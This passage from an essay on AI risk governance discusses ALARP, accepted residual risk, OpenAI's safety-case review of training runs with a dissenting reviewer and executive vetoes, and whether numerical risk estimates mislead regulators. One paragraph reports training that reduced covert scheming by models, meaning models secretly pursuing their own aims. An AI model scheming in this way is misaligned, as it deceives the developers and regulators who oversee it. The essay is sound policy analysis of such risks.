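A developer that meets the limit may still have to reduce risk further. Under the British principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), an operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. That benefit is the harm the safeguard prevents on average, so ALARP relies on expected harm even if the limit uses another measure.

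Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases this problem. It can do so only if someone first puts a finite value on the catastrophe, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. If we count only people alive today, a safeguard that reduces the yearly chance of human extinction by one in a million prevents 8,000 expected deaths a year, which is worth $80 billion a year at $10 million per death. Under ALARP, a developer would have to adopt nearly any such safeguard it could afford, and counting future generations would strengthen the case.

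According to Koessler and colleagues, critics find the principle vague and fear it leads to excessive caution and less innovation. An equally serious difficulty for AI is that the developer has to estimate how much each safeguard reduces a risk that nobody can measure. A company that wanted to avoid an expensive safeguard could estimate that its benefit is small.

Someone also has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues cite training that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, used to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The training cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and a developer that releases such a model accepts the remaining risk. But most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe had no part in that decision. This is a strong reason for regulators,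 rather than companies, to set the limit, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The proposal partly answers Feakins and colleagues' objection that AI safety cases usually examine a finished model and neglect the decisions that shaped it. It also covers risks that arise before release, which a time horizon starting on the release date would miss.

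*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. A second member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI is supposed to pause every run that depends on it. Bu mentions no numerical limit on risk.

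Without such a limit, the training team and the dissenter could agree on the probability of a disaster and still disagree about whether to proceed. If every reviewer applied the same limit, their vetoes would allow a run to continue only if the highest of their estimates was below it, which is stricter than applying the limit to any average of the estimates. But the reviewers (the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist) all work for the company that wants to train the model, so even their highest estimate might be lower than an outsider's.

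### Do numbers create false confidence?

Koessler and colleagues worry that companies could exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the results they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility". A yearly risk of 1 in 40,000 in a safety case sounds as if someone had measured it, even if it is the product of several guesses, and a regulator might trust it more than an admission that nobody knows the risk.

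Collman and colleagues argue that leaving the numbers out is worse than publishing a guess and updating it as companies learn more. Their essay appeared in a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but gives only their own views. They reviewed the frameworks of five developers, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or provided for estimating probabilities. A company that keeps building more capable models under such a framework is still assuming that whatever the framework leaves out is unlikely enough to ignore. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

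An outsider can sometimes work out roughly what level of risk a company must be assuming from its safety spending. Suppose a developer declines to spend $100 million a year on a safeguard that would halve the risk of a disaster killing a million people. If it values each life at $10 million, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so declining makes sense only if the yearly risk is below 1 in 50,000. The developer may never have written that figure down, which would make it harder for critics to challenge.

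This reply is a convincing argument for publishing estimates, but less so for relying on them, because a published guess can still mislead a regulator who treats it as a measurement. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps of an attack, so that no one person can control the final figure. That would help, provided each estimate assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. A regulator could also block a release if the estimate was above the limit, and require the model to pass its capability tests before release even if the estimate was below it.
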